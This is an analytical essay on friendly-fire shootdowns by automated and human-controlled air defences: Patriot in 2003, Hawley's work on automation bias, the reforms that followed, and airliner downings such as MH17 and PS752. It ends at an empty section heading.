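Turning the firing key on an Aegis ship under Auto-Special works much like ordering Patriot launchers to be made ready, but in the demonstration at Dahlgren everyone in the room knew that the missiles would launch. In the Karbala Gap, the person who gave the order was at a different post from the crews, whose firing mode determined what the order would do. Nor could the launchers be prepared without firing, because making them ready removed the only barrier. The army later added a setting that requires explicit consent to fire even when the launchers are ready, as Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

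The battalion could use the standby period to take a second look at the target, but only before the order was given. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, reported that an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, and that the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and his account of that night relies on unnamed sources. CNA also found that the operator did not examine the track information before giving the order.

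### An aircraft or a false track

The sources also disagree about what the computer had labelled as a missile. In 2017, Hawley attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On this account, the screen showed a ballistic missile where there was nothing. The interceptor flew there, switched on its own seeker, and found White's jet nearby. But CENTCOM's summary and CNA both say that Patriot misclassified the Hornet, as Hawley had also written in 2011.

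If the computer had mislabelled a real aircraft, a second look at the speed read-out might have exposed the error at once, but a false track might have shown a false speed as well. The E-3's report of friendly aircraft nearby would still have been a reason for caution, though it would not have shown that there was no missile.

An incident about 100 miles further south gives some support to the misclassification account. According to Riggs, a battery's screen there also showed the other Hornet first as an unknown track and then as a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they had more time because they were further from the front. They waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. If their launchers were also on standby, the safeguard worked as commanders had intended.

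Both kinds of error had occurred before. Riggs saw false tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal army report described false tracks at a battery in Jordan too, and criticised the failure to pass this information to units in Kuwait.

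Riggs is most reliable on what he saw himself. His unnamed sources told him the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but the British inquiry contradicts this. He also reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working on 2 April. If that is right, investigators could not replay the engagement as the Vincennes investigators had done with that ship's tapes, and the disagreement over the track may never be settled.

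The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed to the operators. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 such encounters, and their errors are independent, both will make the mistake only once in 10,000. But if the same interference or software fault affects both, they may make it together nearly once in 100. These batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the second report added much less than a report from a different kind of sensor would have. The E-3 carried such a sensor, and its crew had identified the Hornets correctly.

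### Whether the director should have aborted the missile

An army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. The board believed the evidence available at the time justified an abort. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what the army had trained them to do, and doubted they knew for certain that they had engaged a Hornet. According to The Washington Post, CENTCOM said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

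The board's point about the information was reasonable, because the E-3 had reported the jets as friendly and the battalion could have looked up the track's speed. If Hawley is right that the director did not mean to fire, the launch was also a warning that something had gone wrong.

But the director had little time to act on any of this. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach a target 20 km away. The real distance is not public, but someone would have had roughly that long to question the track, check it and get an abort order to the right battery. The director also believed that the target was a missile, perhaps with a chemical warhead, about to hit American troops, so the unplanned launch may have looked like good luck. Aborting would have meant giving up the shot before there was a reason to doubt the target.

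Hawley is therefore more persuasive about the reprimand, although the board was right that an abort was technically possible. The better opportunity came earlier, when the launchers were still on standby and someone could have checked the track without reversing a decision. Even then, only seconds remained before the predicted impact.

### What the Defense Science Board found

From August 2003 to June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls and says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

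The first was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. This finding fits the loss of the Tornado, although the fault there was in the aircraft and the battery's equipment was working. The public accounts do not establish what part IFF played in the loss of the Hornet.

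The second was poor sharing of information between Patriot, Aegis and the radar planes. The links and software needed to exchange data and match tracks did not exist, although people tended to assume that the systems did this routinely. A battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion as its closest connection. The problem applied to both shootdowns, since the Tornado battery had a poor link to headquarters and another system's screen already showed the Hornet as a friend. CNA adds that planners had not set up return corridors for the Hornets, which would have let Patriot crews know where to expect friendly aircraft. The task force also recommended such corridors.

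The third shortfall was in how crews operated Patriot. The system's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

The task force nevertheless judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the task force rated the ninth a probable success. Arms Control Today reported that Patriots did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so a harder test was possible. But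 the crews had to intercept them at high altitude because of the fear of chemical warheads.

### One flight in 20,000, or one shot in five

Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 flights, an error rate of roughly 1 in 20,000. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, but the first is a rate per flight and the second a rate per engagement.

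| | Patriot fired | Patriot did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 2 | 40,998 | 41,000 |
| Ballistic missiles threatening defended areas | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 40,998 | 41,009 |

The first row shows the risk to a pilot, which was 2 in 41,000, or about 0.005 per cent per flight. The first column shows the chance that a Patriot was firing at a friendly aircraft, which was 2 in 11. The second figure is much higher because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low error rate produced two mistaken shots alongside only nine correct ones.

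The second figure would change with the enemy's behaviour even if Patriot stayed the same. If Iraq had fired 900 threatening missiles and Patriots had engaged them all, the two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 per cent of the engagements. If Iraq had fired none, every Patriot shot would have hit a friendly aircraft. The main problem with using a mode designed for a mass attack in a war where attacks are rare is that mistakes make up a larger share of the engagements.

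Both rates are imprecise because they rest on only two shootdowns. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Some of the 41,000 flights probably never came within a Patriot's range, which would make the risk to those that did higher than 1 in 20,000. But several batteries could observe the same flight repeatedly, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of opportunities for a mistake, which makes the error rate per observation far lower.

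The 18 per cent figure for all 11 shots also does not show that crews should have stopped firing at targets labelled as ballistic missiles. Nine of the ten engagements that began with that label were against real missiles. If that proportion held, firing would have the lower expected loss unless destroying a friendly jet was more than nine times as bad as letting a missile through. The combined figure hides the much worse record of the anti-radiation missile label, since the only engagement based on it killed the Tornado's crew. One case is too few for a rate, but it supports the British inquiry's view that the criteria were too broad.

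The two shootdowns understate how often Patriot's computers mislabelled tracks. The errors were much more common, but people stopped some of them from leading to shots. According to Riggs, the day after White died, the screen of a battery in White's area showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire by itself, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

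## Why Patriot crews did not stop the launches, and what the Army changed

The officers who ignored those 15 tracks went against their training, which had taught crews to trust Patriot. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain why crews had relied so heavily on the computer. Hawley recalls that Vane described the crews' work in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

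### The Patriot Vigilance project

Hawley's team called the study the Patriot Vigilance project because Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance". Boards of inquiry had already gone through each operator's actions, and Vane did not want another such account. He wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it. (MANPRINT is the army's programme for matching equipment to the people who use it.)

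The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watching crews train. They briefed Vane in October and followed up with a technical report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The Army then kept them on for five years to help carry out their recommendations.

Their causal chain begins with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. They gave little thought to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how often the computer and crew together would reach the right decision.

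Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and crew training and procedures never included warnings about it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Riggs's account of the false tracks in Jordan, which nobody reported to units in Kuwait, suggests that the failure to warn crews continued up to the invasion.

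Crews went to war believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Its apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews rehearsed air battles much as they rehearsed setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine on which their units graded them. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion's command centre, the two places where someone could have stopped a shot.

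Hawley concludes that the stage was set for automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### How well the explanation holds up

The Defense Science Board's findings support the middle of this chain. Its task force, which finished work four months before Hawley briefed Vane, also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. But the first two shortfalls it listed were failures of IFF and data sharing, which Hawley's chain leaves out. His model explains why crews believed the missile label better than it explains why a friendly jet was labelled a missile.

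The project also worked backwards from two disasters. To find out which causes mattered most, the team would have had to compare the crews involved with others who saw false tracks and held their fire. Hawley's account of the project includes no such comparison.

In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automating air defence. After the shootdowns, a specialist from the army's inquiry told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This account comes from Hawley himself, with hindsight, but *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) shows that he was publishing on the subject nine years before the invasion. He claims that researchers can predict what kinds of error people will make, but admits that they are poor at predicting when or how often.

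Hawley criticizes his own profession just as harshly. He reviewed the human-factors assessments of Patriot back to the mid-1980s and found that they covered controls, displays and users' opinions, but not whether crews were losing effective control of the weapon. None mentioned the Vincennes shootdown.

### Does a poorly trained crew make the system fully automatic?

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Whether that is true depends on how well the crew can tell the computer's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the computer raises 100 missile alarms, of which 90 are real missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft:

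| Crew | Friendly aircraft hit | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every shot | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects half the alarms at random | 5 | 45 |
| Checks each track competently | 2 | 2 |

The first crew gets exactly the results the computer would get alone, which is Hawley's point. The second intervenes often, but in saving five aircraft it lets 45 missiles through. Only the third crew makes supervision worthwhile, and to do that it must know what a false track looks like and have time to check for one.

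The Tornado's loss fits the first row, since an officer probably approved the computer's mistake. But other crews with much the same training did not approve everything. On the night White died, the officers further south, who had more time, checked the flight data and held their fire. Poor training therefore made crews more likely to go along with the computer, but did not guarantee that they would. The crew that ignored all 15 tracks the next day may have recognised them as false. Or it may have stopped believing any alarm, which would have been disastrous if one of the missiles had been real.

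Hawley's second claim is that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over. They lose track of the situation, notice problems late, and need time to work out what is happening. This may well be true in general, but the 2003 shootdowns are not good examples of it, because in both cases the operators were paying attention and believed what the screen showed them.

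Hawley's better argument is that operators get less practice when the computer handles routine engagements, yet they must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. They need to understand their system more deeply than operators of a simpler weapon need to understand theirs, because they have to recognise when it has made an error. Simulators help, but it is hard to train people for extreme situations that their instructors have not imagined.

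### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley uses the design researcher Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that is too unreliable to leave alone but reliable enough for its supervisors to lose the habit of checking it. Hawley argues that Patriot is in this position and that similar systems will stay there for the foreseeable future.

If a computer gets a share *e* of its engagements wrong and the crew catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of engagements that end in a wrong shot is *e* × (1 − *c*). With a 10 per cent error rate and a crew that catches half the errors, five engagements in 100 go wrong. If engineers cut the error rate to 2 per cent, but the crew comes to trust the computer so much that it catches no errors, two in 100 go wrong. The system is then safer even though the crew's supervision no longer prevents any wrong shots.

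The middle ground is therefore not always worse than what came before. Problems arise when commanders count on a check that no longer exists, or move the weapon to a place where the computer errs more often. If the same trusting crew works in crowded airspace and the error rate returns to 10 per cent, all ten wrong shots in every 100 go ahead. Something like this happened to Patriot between 1991, when it hit no friendly aircraft, and 2003.

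In 2004, Hawley's team made operator expertise one of its two main recommendations. By 2017, he doubted that training could solve the problem. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. Bode and Watts agree that automation has left air-defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that training alone will not solve the problem. They want international law to set limits on such weapons.

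Hawley does not go that far. He still supports automatic fire against saturation attacks, provided that users accept that the system can be wrong and crews build up their skill on difficult cases. He also wants developers to try out prototypes with experienced operators early enough to change the design, because by the time the army runs its formal tests it is usually too late.

### Who may fire

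The air force, which has operational control of army Patriot units, made the most drastic change. After the second shootdown, it required batteries to get specific permission from an air force controller for each engagement, even in self-defence. Riggs's sources described a battery that could still fire on its own authority the day after White died, so the order may have taken time to reach every unit.

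The new rule made some sense, because an air force controller could see more of the sky than a battery could. The E-3 radar plane had correctly identified White's jet, so he might well have survived if the battery had asked before firing.

But asking permission takes time. Suppose a battery has 60 seconds between establishing a track and its last useful shot. If the battery takes 15 seconds to send a request, the battalion 15 to pass it on, the controller 15 to decide, and the battalion another 15 to relay the answer, permission arrives just as the time runs out. A failed radio link would also prevent the battery from firing at all, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had only a makeshift link to its headquarters.

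It is unclear how much time crews have to decide, even in the Tornado case. Hawley (2007) says the crew had less than 10 seconds, whereas the British inquiry gave about a minute. A quick controller might have had time to recognise the jet within a minute, but with less than 10 seconds, a request to the controller would have been pointless.

Hawley thinks the rule effectively stopped Patriot from defending against ballistic missiles. Iraq fired no more of them at areas the batteries were defending, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. The air force still held the authority when he wrote in January 2017.

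### New settings, a new command post and harder training

The Army's own changes were less drastic. It named the new consent setting Weapon Safe. Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal that some units had kept using launcher standby to prevent automatic shots, and that Weapon Safe gave them the same protection without the drawbacks of standby.

The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. It would take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in the van if the trial showed that a larger team with a better view of the sky would decide more accurately and still in time. This addresses the isolation of the 2003 batteries, but the Vincennes had such a room too, and the officers in it still acted on a false report.

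Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught operators to ask the computer for evidence for or against the label it had given a track. The Defense Science Board had asked for training with "unbriefed surprises", because a crew that knows a false track is coming learns little about spotting one. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong.

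Hawley's team wanted to go further, so it ran a demonstration with the air-defence school in which experts coached an operational unit through repeated practice on hard problems. The results were good, and the Army let units acquire the extra training equipment, but it did little to rebuild its courses around the coaching method, which the team thought mattered more.

### What later tests found

The first major software revision after the war, PDB-6, was supposed to fix many of the faults of 2003. When the army tested it with soldiers at the controls, friendly-fire shootdowns, and the dropped or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley (2007). The software and crews were unsafe together, but the results could not show how much each contributed because the crews had not reached their training goals before the test.

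The request to release the software to units mostly left out these human problems. Hawley attributed this to army bureaucracy. The rules required the programme manager to produce a plan to correct any equipment fault found in a test, but if the test revealed poor training, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible but not make them respond.

Assessing the next version, PDB-6.5, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) judged that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. The test of PDB-7, which ended in January 2013, showed that training was still inadequate for complex engagements. DOT&E said the Army had made the problem worse by transferring many of the unit's experienced operators before the test.

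The same report repeated several older recommendations that were directly relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. DOT&E wanted the army to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and to launch test targets without warning the crew. It also wanted a flight test against a target that behaved like an anti-radiation missile, to check the army's computer models. That recommendation was still open ten years after a battery mistook a Tornado for such a missile.

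PDB-8 was meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks. Its main test ended in November 2017, and DOT&E found PDB-8 at least as effective as PDB-7. But the long-standing training shortfalls continued, and testers found new problems in how the system and its operators worked together. The details are classified. The public reports on PDB-7 and PDB-8 give no rate of mistaken shots, so outsiders cannot tell whether such shots became rarer.

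These findings support most of Hawley's 2017 account of what remained unfixed. He said that training had new content but was not much longer, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, which he thinks takes several years. He also said that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Ukraine and the Gulf

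Ukraine began using Patriot in 2023 and has to defend itself against large attacks while its own jets are in the air. On 26 August 2024, one of its newly delivered F-16s crashed during a Russian drone and missile attack, killing the pilot, Oleksii Mes. A member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, blamed a Patriot and poor coordination between units, but nobody had produced evidence for this at the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024).

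Press reports on 31 August then contradicted each other. Two unnamed senior American officers called Patriot fire unlikely in the New York Times, while The Telegraph reported that the early investigation pointed to Patriot (Kyiv Independent, *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire*, 2024). *NYT* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) mentions mechanical failure and pilot error as other possibilities. American experts joined the investigation (Novikov and Arhirova, *Ukrainian president fires air force commander after fatal F-16 crash*, 2024). The air force commander's dismissal is not evidence of what hit the jet, if anything did.

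The most specific explanation comes from The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who suggested that a Patriot may have shot down the F-16 because Ukraine's batteries lacked Link 16, a secure network for sharing the positions of aircraft (EurAsian Times, *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet*). This is plausible, because the batteries of 2003 had a similar lack of shared information, but it remains the claim of unnamed sources. Even if it is right, a missing data link could have misled a crew that approved the shot just as easily as one that failed to stop an automatic launch.

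On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian air attacks, but Patriot was apparently not involved. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery. However, three people familiar with the first reports told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm this independently, although The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes a similar report in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

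On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft fired on it, and the pilot ejected. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire. If the early accounts of both incidents are correct, neither is evidence about how well Patriot crews now supervise their weapon.

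## Shootdowns by crews who made every decision themselves

Crews have destroyed airliners and friendly jets even when a person had to approve every shot, which is the obvious remedy if a veto that lasts only seconds is weak protection. USS Vincennes shot down an airliner this way in 1988. Six shootdowns since 2001 can serve as a rough comparison group for the automatic systems. In most of them a person apparently chose to fire, though the evidence varies.

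| Date | Aircraft | Weapon | Time to decide | Deaths | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2001 | Siberia Airlines 1812 | Ukrainian S-200 missile | Not public | 78 | Investigators blamed the missile; Ukraine never accepted liability |
| 17 July 2014 | Malaysia Airlines MH17 | Buk missile | Not public | 298 | Investigators and a Dutch court agree on the weapon; Russia denies involvement |
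| 8 January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines PS752 | Iranian Tor missiles | 43 seconds, by Iran's timeline | 176 | Iran admits firing; the causes are in dispute |
| 25 December 2024 | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Russian air-defence missiles | Not public | 38 | Russia admits that its missiles exploded nearby |
| 2 March 2026 | Three US F-15Es | Reportedly missiles from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Not public | 0 | Preliminary |
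| 4 December 2026 | US F-16 | Another US aircraft | Not public | 0 | Preliminary |

### Siberia Airlines 1812

The Siberia Airlines Tu-154 was flying over the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk while Ukrainian forces practised with live missiles on the Crimean coast. One crew launched a long-range S-200 missile at a target drone. The missile follows the reflection of a radar beam that its crew points at the target, but this one apparently followed the reflection from the airliner instead. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air crashes for several former Soviet states, concluded that an S-200 had destroyed the plane. Ukraine at first denied this and later compensated the families.

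Bode and Watts see much the same problems between crew and machine in this case as in the Vincennes shootdown, but the two cases are only loosely alike. The crew in Crimea was aiming at a drone, and no one is known to have mistaken the airliner for an enemy. A person approved the launch, but that approval did not determine what the missile would hit.

Nobody was attacking, so lack of time does not explain the error. The organisers could have closed the airspace out to the missile's full range, or asked air traffic controllers before each launch whether an airliner was in line with the target. After launch, switching off the beam would have left the missile with nothing to follow, but someone would first have had to notice that it had gone astray.

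### Malaysia Airlines MH17

International investigators concluded that the Buk launcher that destroyed MH17 had come from Russia and fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in absentia of murder and acquitted a third Russian. The court did not establish who had been inside the launcher.

A Buk battery normally has a radar vehicle, a command vehicle and one or more launchers. This launcher was apparently working alone in a field near the town of Snizhne, without the wider radar picture or access to civilian air traffic data. Steve Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons quoted by Bode and Watts, thinks the crew would have known little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. Older Buks, designed for a war against NATO, may be poor at telling civilian aircraft from military ones.

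Some experts think the crew mistook the Boeing for a Ukrainian military transport. This is plausible, since Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks. But most of the traffic at that height was civilian. The Dutch Safety Board counted 160 flights over eastern Ukraine that day before the authorities closed the airspace.

The firing mode is uncertain. Bode and Watts say the launcher may have been in an automatic or a semi-automatic mode. Zaloga says that everything is automatic once a launch begins, but even if he is right, someone still had to start the launch.

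A link to air traffic control would probably have saved the plane. It was on a filed route, and controllers in the Russian city of Rostov knew it was coming because they were about to take it over. However, a crew operating a launcher in secret had reasons not to call them. Closing the airspace would have protected the plane whatever the crew did, but Ukraine had left it open at that altitude, and all but one of the airlines kept to their usual routes.

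### Ukraine International Airlines PS752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, to retaliate for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterattack, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps placed mobile air defences around Tehran. One was a Tor, a vehicle that carries its own radars, short-range missiles and a crew of three or four. About four hours after the attack on the bases, its crew fired at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran's international airport.

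The fullest public account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team of officials who compared Iran's reports with other evidence, some of it classified. They found no reason to doubt the times Iran gave for the following events, but questioned whether some of the events took place.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 metres, according to Iran |
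| 05:55 | PS752 gets clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:07 | The crew switches the launcher from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator begins to assess the plane as a target |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
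| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the plane |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The plane hits the ground |

#### The misaligned launcher

A Tor launcher must be aligned to north for its screen to show correctly where a target is coming from. According to Iran, the crew failed to realign the launcher after moving it, which rotated everything on the screen by about 105 degrees.

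PS752 was flying a course of 309 degrees, roughly north-west. According to World of Aviation, quoting Iran's 2020 report, the operator saw a course of 056 degrees, roughly north-east, which is an error of 107 degrees clockwise. Janes, a defence publisher, noted that the same report also gave the false direction as 52 degrees, and Iran's final report put the error at 105 degrees. With any of these figures, a plane coming from the airport in the south-east would have appeared to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

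A rotation of 105 degrees puts a plane 10 km away about 16 km from its true position on the screen. It does not change the plane's displayed distance from the radar, speed or altitude. The operator should therefore still have been able to see that the plane was climbing, which would be odd for a cruise missile nearing its target. But the Canadian team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude.

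Bode and Watts argue that the plane's speed, its altitude and its position in a civilian corridor should have identified it as civilian. The first two points are good, but the third fails if Iran's account is right, because the rotated screen showed the plane outside the corridor.

#### How many seconds the operator had

Three days after the shootdown, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the IRGC's aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". According to Iran's own timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after he started to assess the plane. He tried to call the coordination centre after 23 seconds and fired 20 seconds later. Hajizadeh may have been referring only to the end of this period, or he may have spoken before anyone had checked the recordings.

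The operator may still have felt that time was running out. The Tor's missiles have a range of 12 to 16 km. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover 12 km in 48 seconds. If he first saw the target at that distance, waiting 43 seconds would have used up nearly all the time he thought he had.

The first missile took 17 seconds to reach the plane. Experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have stopped it at any point by cutting off its radar guidance. He fired a second missile 13 seconds after the first exploded, apparently because the target was still flying.

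#### The call that did not get through

Iranian procedure required the operator to get approval from the coordination centre before firing. World of Aviation reported that an operator who could not reach the centre and received no order was not authorised to fire. On paper, this was human-in-the-loop control that defaulted to not firing.

But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the launcher was built to enforce the rule. An Aegis ship can't launch a missile until someone turns a key, whereas this Tor's operator could apparently fire alone. An electronic lock that only the coordination centre could open would have saved PS752, but it would also have disarmed every launcher that lost contact with the centre during a real attack. The American air force accepted that risk when it made Patriot crews ask permission to fire.

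It is unclear why the call failed. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. But it pointed out that overload should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not said that it did. The centre's recordings contain no message from the operator, and the team could not confirm that he had tried to send one.

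### Canada's criticism of Iran's account

For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the plane, and bulldozers began clearing the crash site within hours. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed the operator's mistakes and treated the armed forces' other decisions as outside its scope. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, and its ministers said that the report had "no hard facts or evidence" (Government of Canada, *Canada confirms receipt of Iran’s accident investigation final report*, 2021).

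Canada's Transportation Safety Board was more measured. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) said the misalignment was a plausible explanation but that Iran had provided no evidence for it. They criticized the report for not explaining how the misalignment happened, how well trained the operator was, or why communication failed. Without those answers, nobody could tell whether Iran had fixed the problem.

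In a study published that June, the Canadian team agreed with Iran on several important points. It concluded that the operator had probably misidentified the plane, found no evidence of a planned attack, and knew of nothing to contradict the claim that he had fired without permission. But it objected to Iran putting all the blame on him.

The team doubted that a 100-metre move would have misaligned the launcher, because a Tor can normally drive that far without being realigned. Transport by trailer with the power off could have caused the error, so it may have dated from the launcher's arrival at about midnight. The team also found it hard to believe that the crew had left the launcher on standby for more than an hour on a night of maximum alert.

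If the team is right, the launcher was probably running when four airliners took off between 05:00 and 05:39. Each would have appeared to come from Iraq, and the crew's superiors should have noticed the error when the crew reported them. According to Iran, the launcher had been operating for only seven minutes when PS752 appeared, so no earlier departure could have revealed the mistake.

If Canada's version is right and the crew saw those four planes on the same rotated screen, then someone correctly decided not to fire at them, though the report does not discuss this. Human approval would have worked four times despite the display error and failed the fifth time, when the operator could not reach his superiors.

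The team could not prove any of this. It inferred from the procedure Iran described that the crew had reported the earlier flights, and outsiders cannot check the classified evidence. Canada was also preparing to seek reparations. Its doubts about the standby period are still persuasive, because a launcher with its radar off would have been little use against the attack Iran expected.

### What could have saved PS752

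The crew could have found the misalignment by watching one airliner take off. If its track appeared in a different direction from the airport, the display was misaligned. The crew needed only someone to tell them when a flight was leaving.

The military had that information. It had taken over the approval of departures at about 04:00, and Iran says a joint civil-military centre received the flight's details. Nobody outside Iran knows whether those details reached the Tor.

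An automatic feed of civilian traffic might not have prevented the shootdown. It would have shown PS752 in its true position, many kilometres from where the crew's rotated display put it. A careful crew might have realised that the two tracks were the same plane, but a frightened one might have taken the radar track, which matched no airliner, for a missile. A spoken warning that an airliner was taking off at 06:12 would have been more useful, because the crew could have relied on the time despite the misalignment.

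The plane's transponder was working, but the Tor may not have been able to read it. Russian military IFF sets can use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and the Canadian team could not determine whether this launcher had a working set. Some Tors have a camera, which might have shown the plane's flashing lights in the dark, although light near the horizon could have obscured them.

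Closing the airport would have been the surest protection. Before PS752 left, 21 flights had landed there that morning and nine had taken off, so at least 30 airliners had crossed the sky the missile crew were watching over the night. The crew had been warned of cruise missiles, but the expected American attack never came. Iran had assessed the risk of misidentification as "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border but "low" for departures from Tehran, and it gave airlines no warning. The US aviation regulator barred American carriers from the area at 03:40, citing possible misidentification, but its notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline.

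### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, missiles damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died, according to Mironov (2026), writing for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

Kazakhstan's investigators reported in February 2025 that metal objects had pierced the aircraft from outside, but did not identify them. By then, President Vladimir Putin had apologised that the incident took place in Russian airspace, without saying that Russia had caused it. In October 2025, he said that two Russian missiles, fired during a Ukrainian drone attack, had exploded about ten metres from the plane. He also mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system.

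Since then, the two governments have mostly discussed the settlement. Their foreign ministries announced in April 2026 that they had agreed on compensation, according to Petrova (2026) in the Russian magazine Profil. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister said they had resolved every issue (Azernews, *Azerbaijan, Russia resolve all issues related to AZAL plane crash, official says*, 2026), and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeated this in July. Lavrov spoke of the "consequences" of the crash, and settling those does not explain why the battery fired.

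This case fits least securely in the comparison group, because these statements do not establish that a person approved the shots. Early news reports identified the weapon as a Pantsir-S1, which can reportedly respond in about six seconds in automatic mode, according to Bode and Watts. If the crew was using that mode, the case belongs with the automatic systems. In either mode, closing Grozny's airspace before opening fire would have protected the plane. The airport's controllers were expecting the flight, so a call from them to the battery might also have protected it.

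### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

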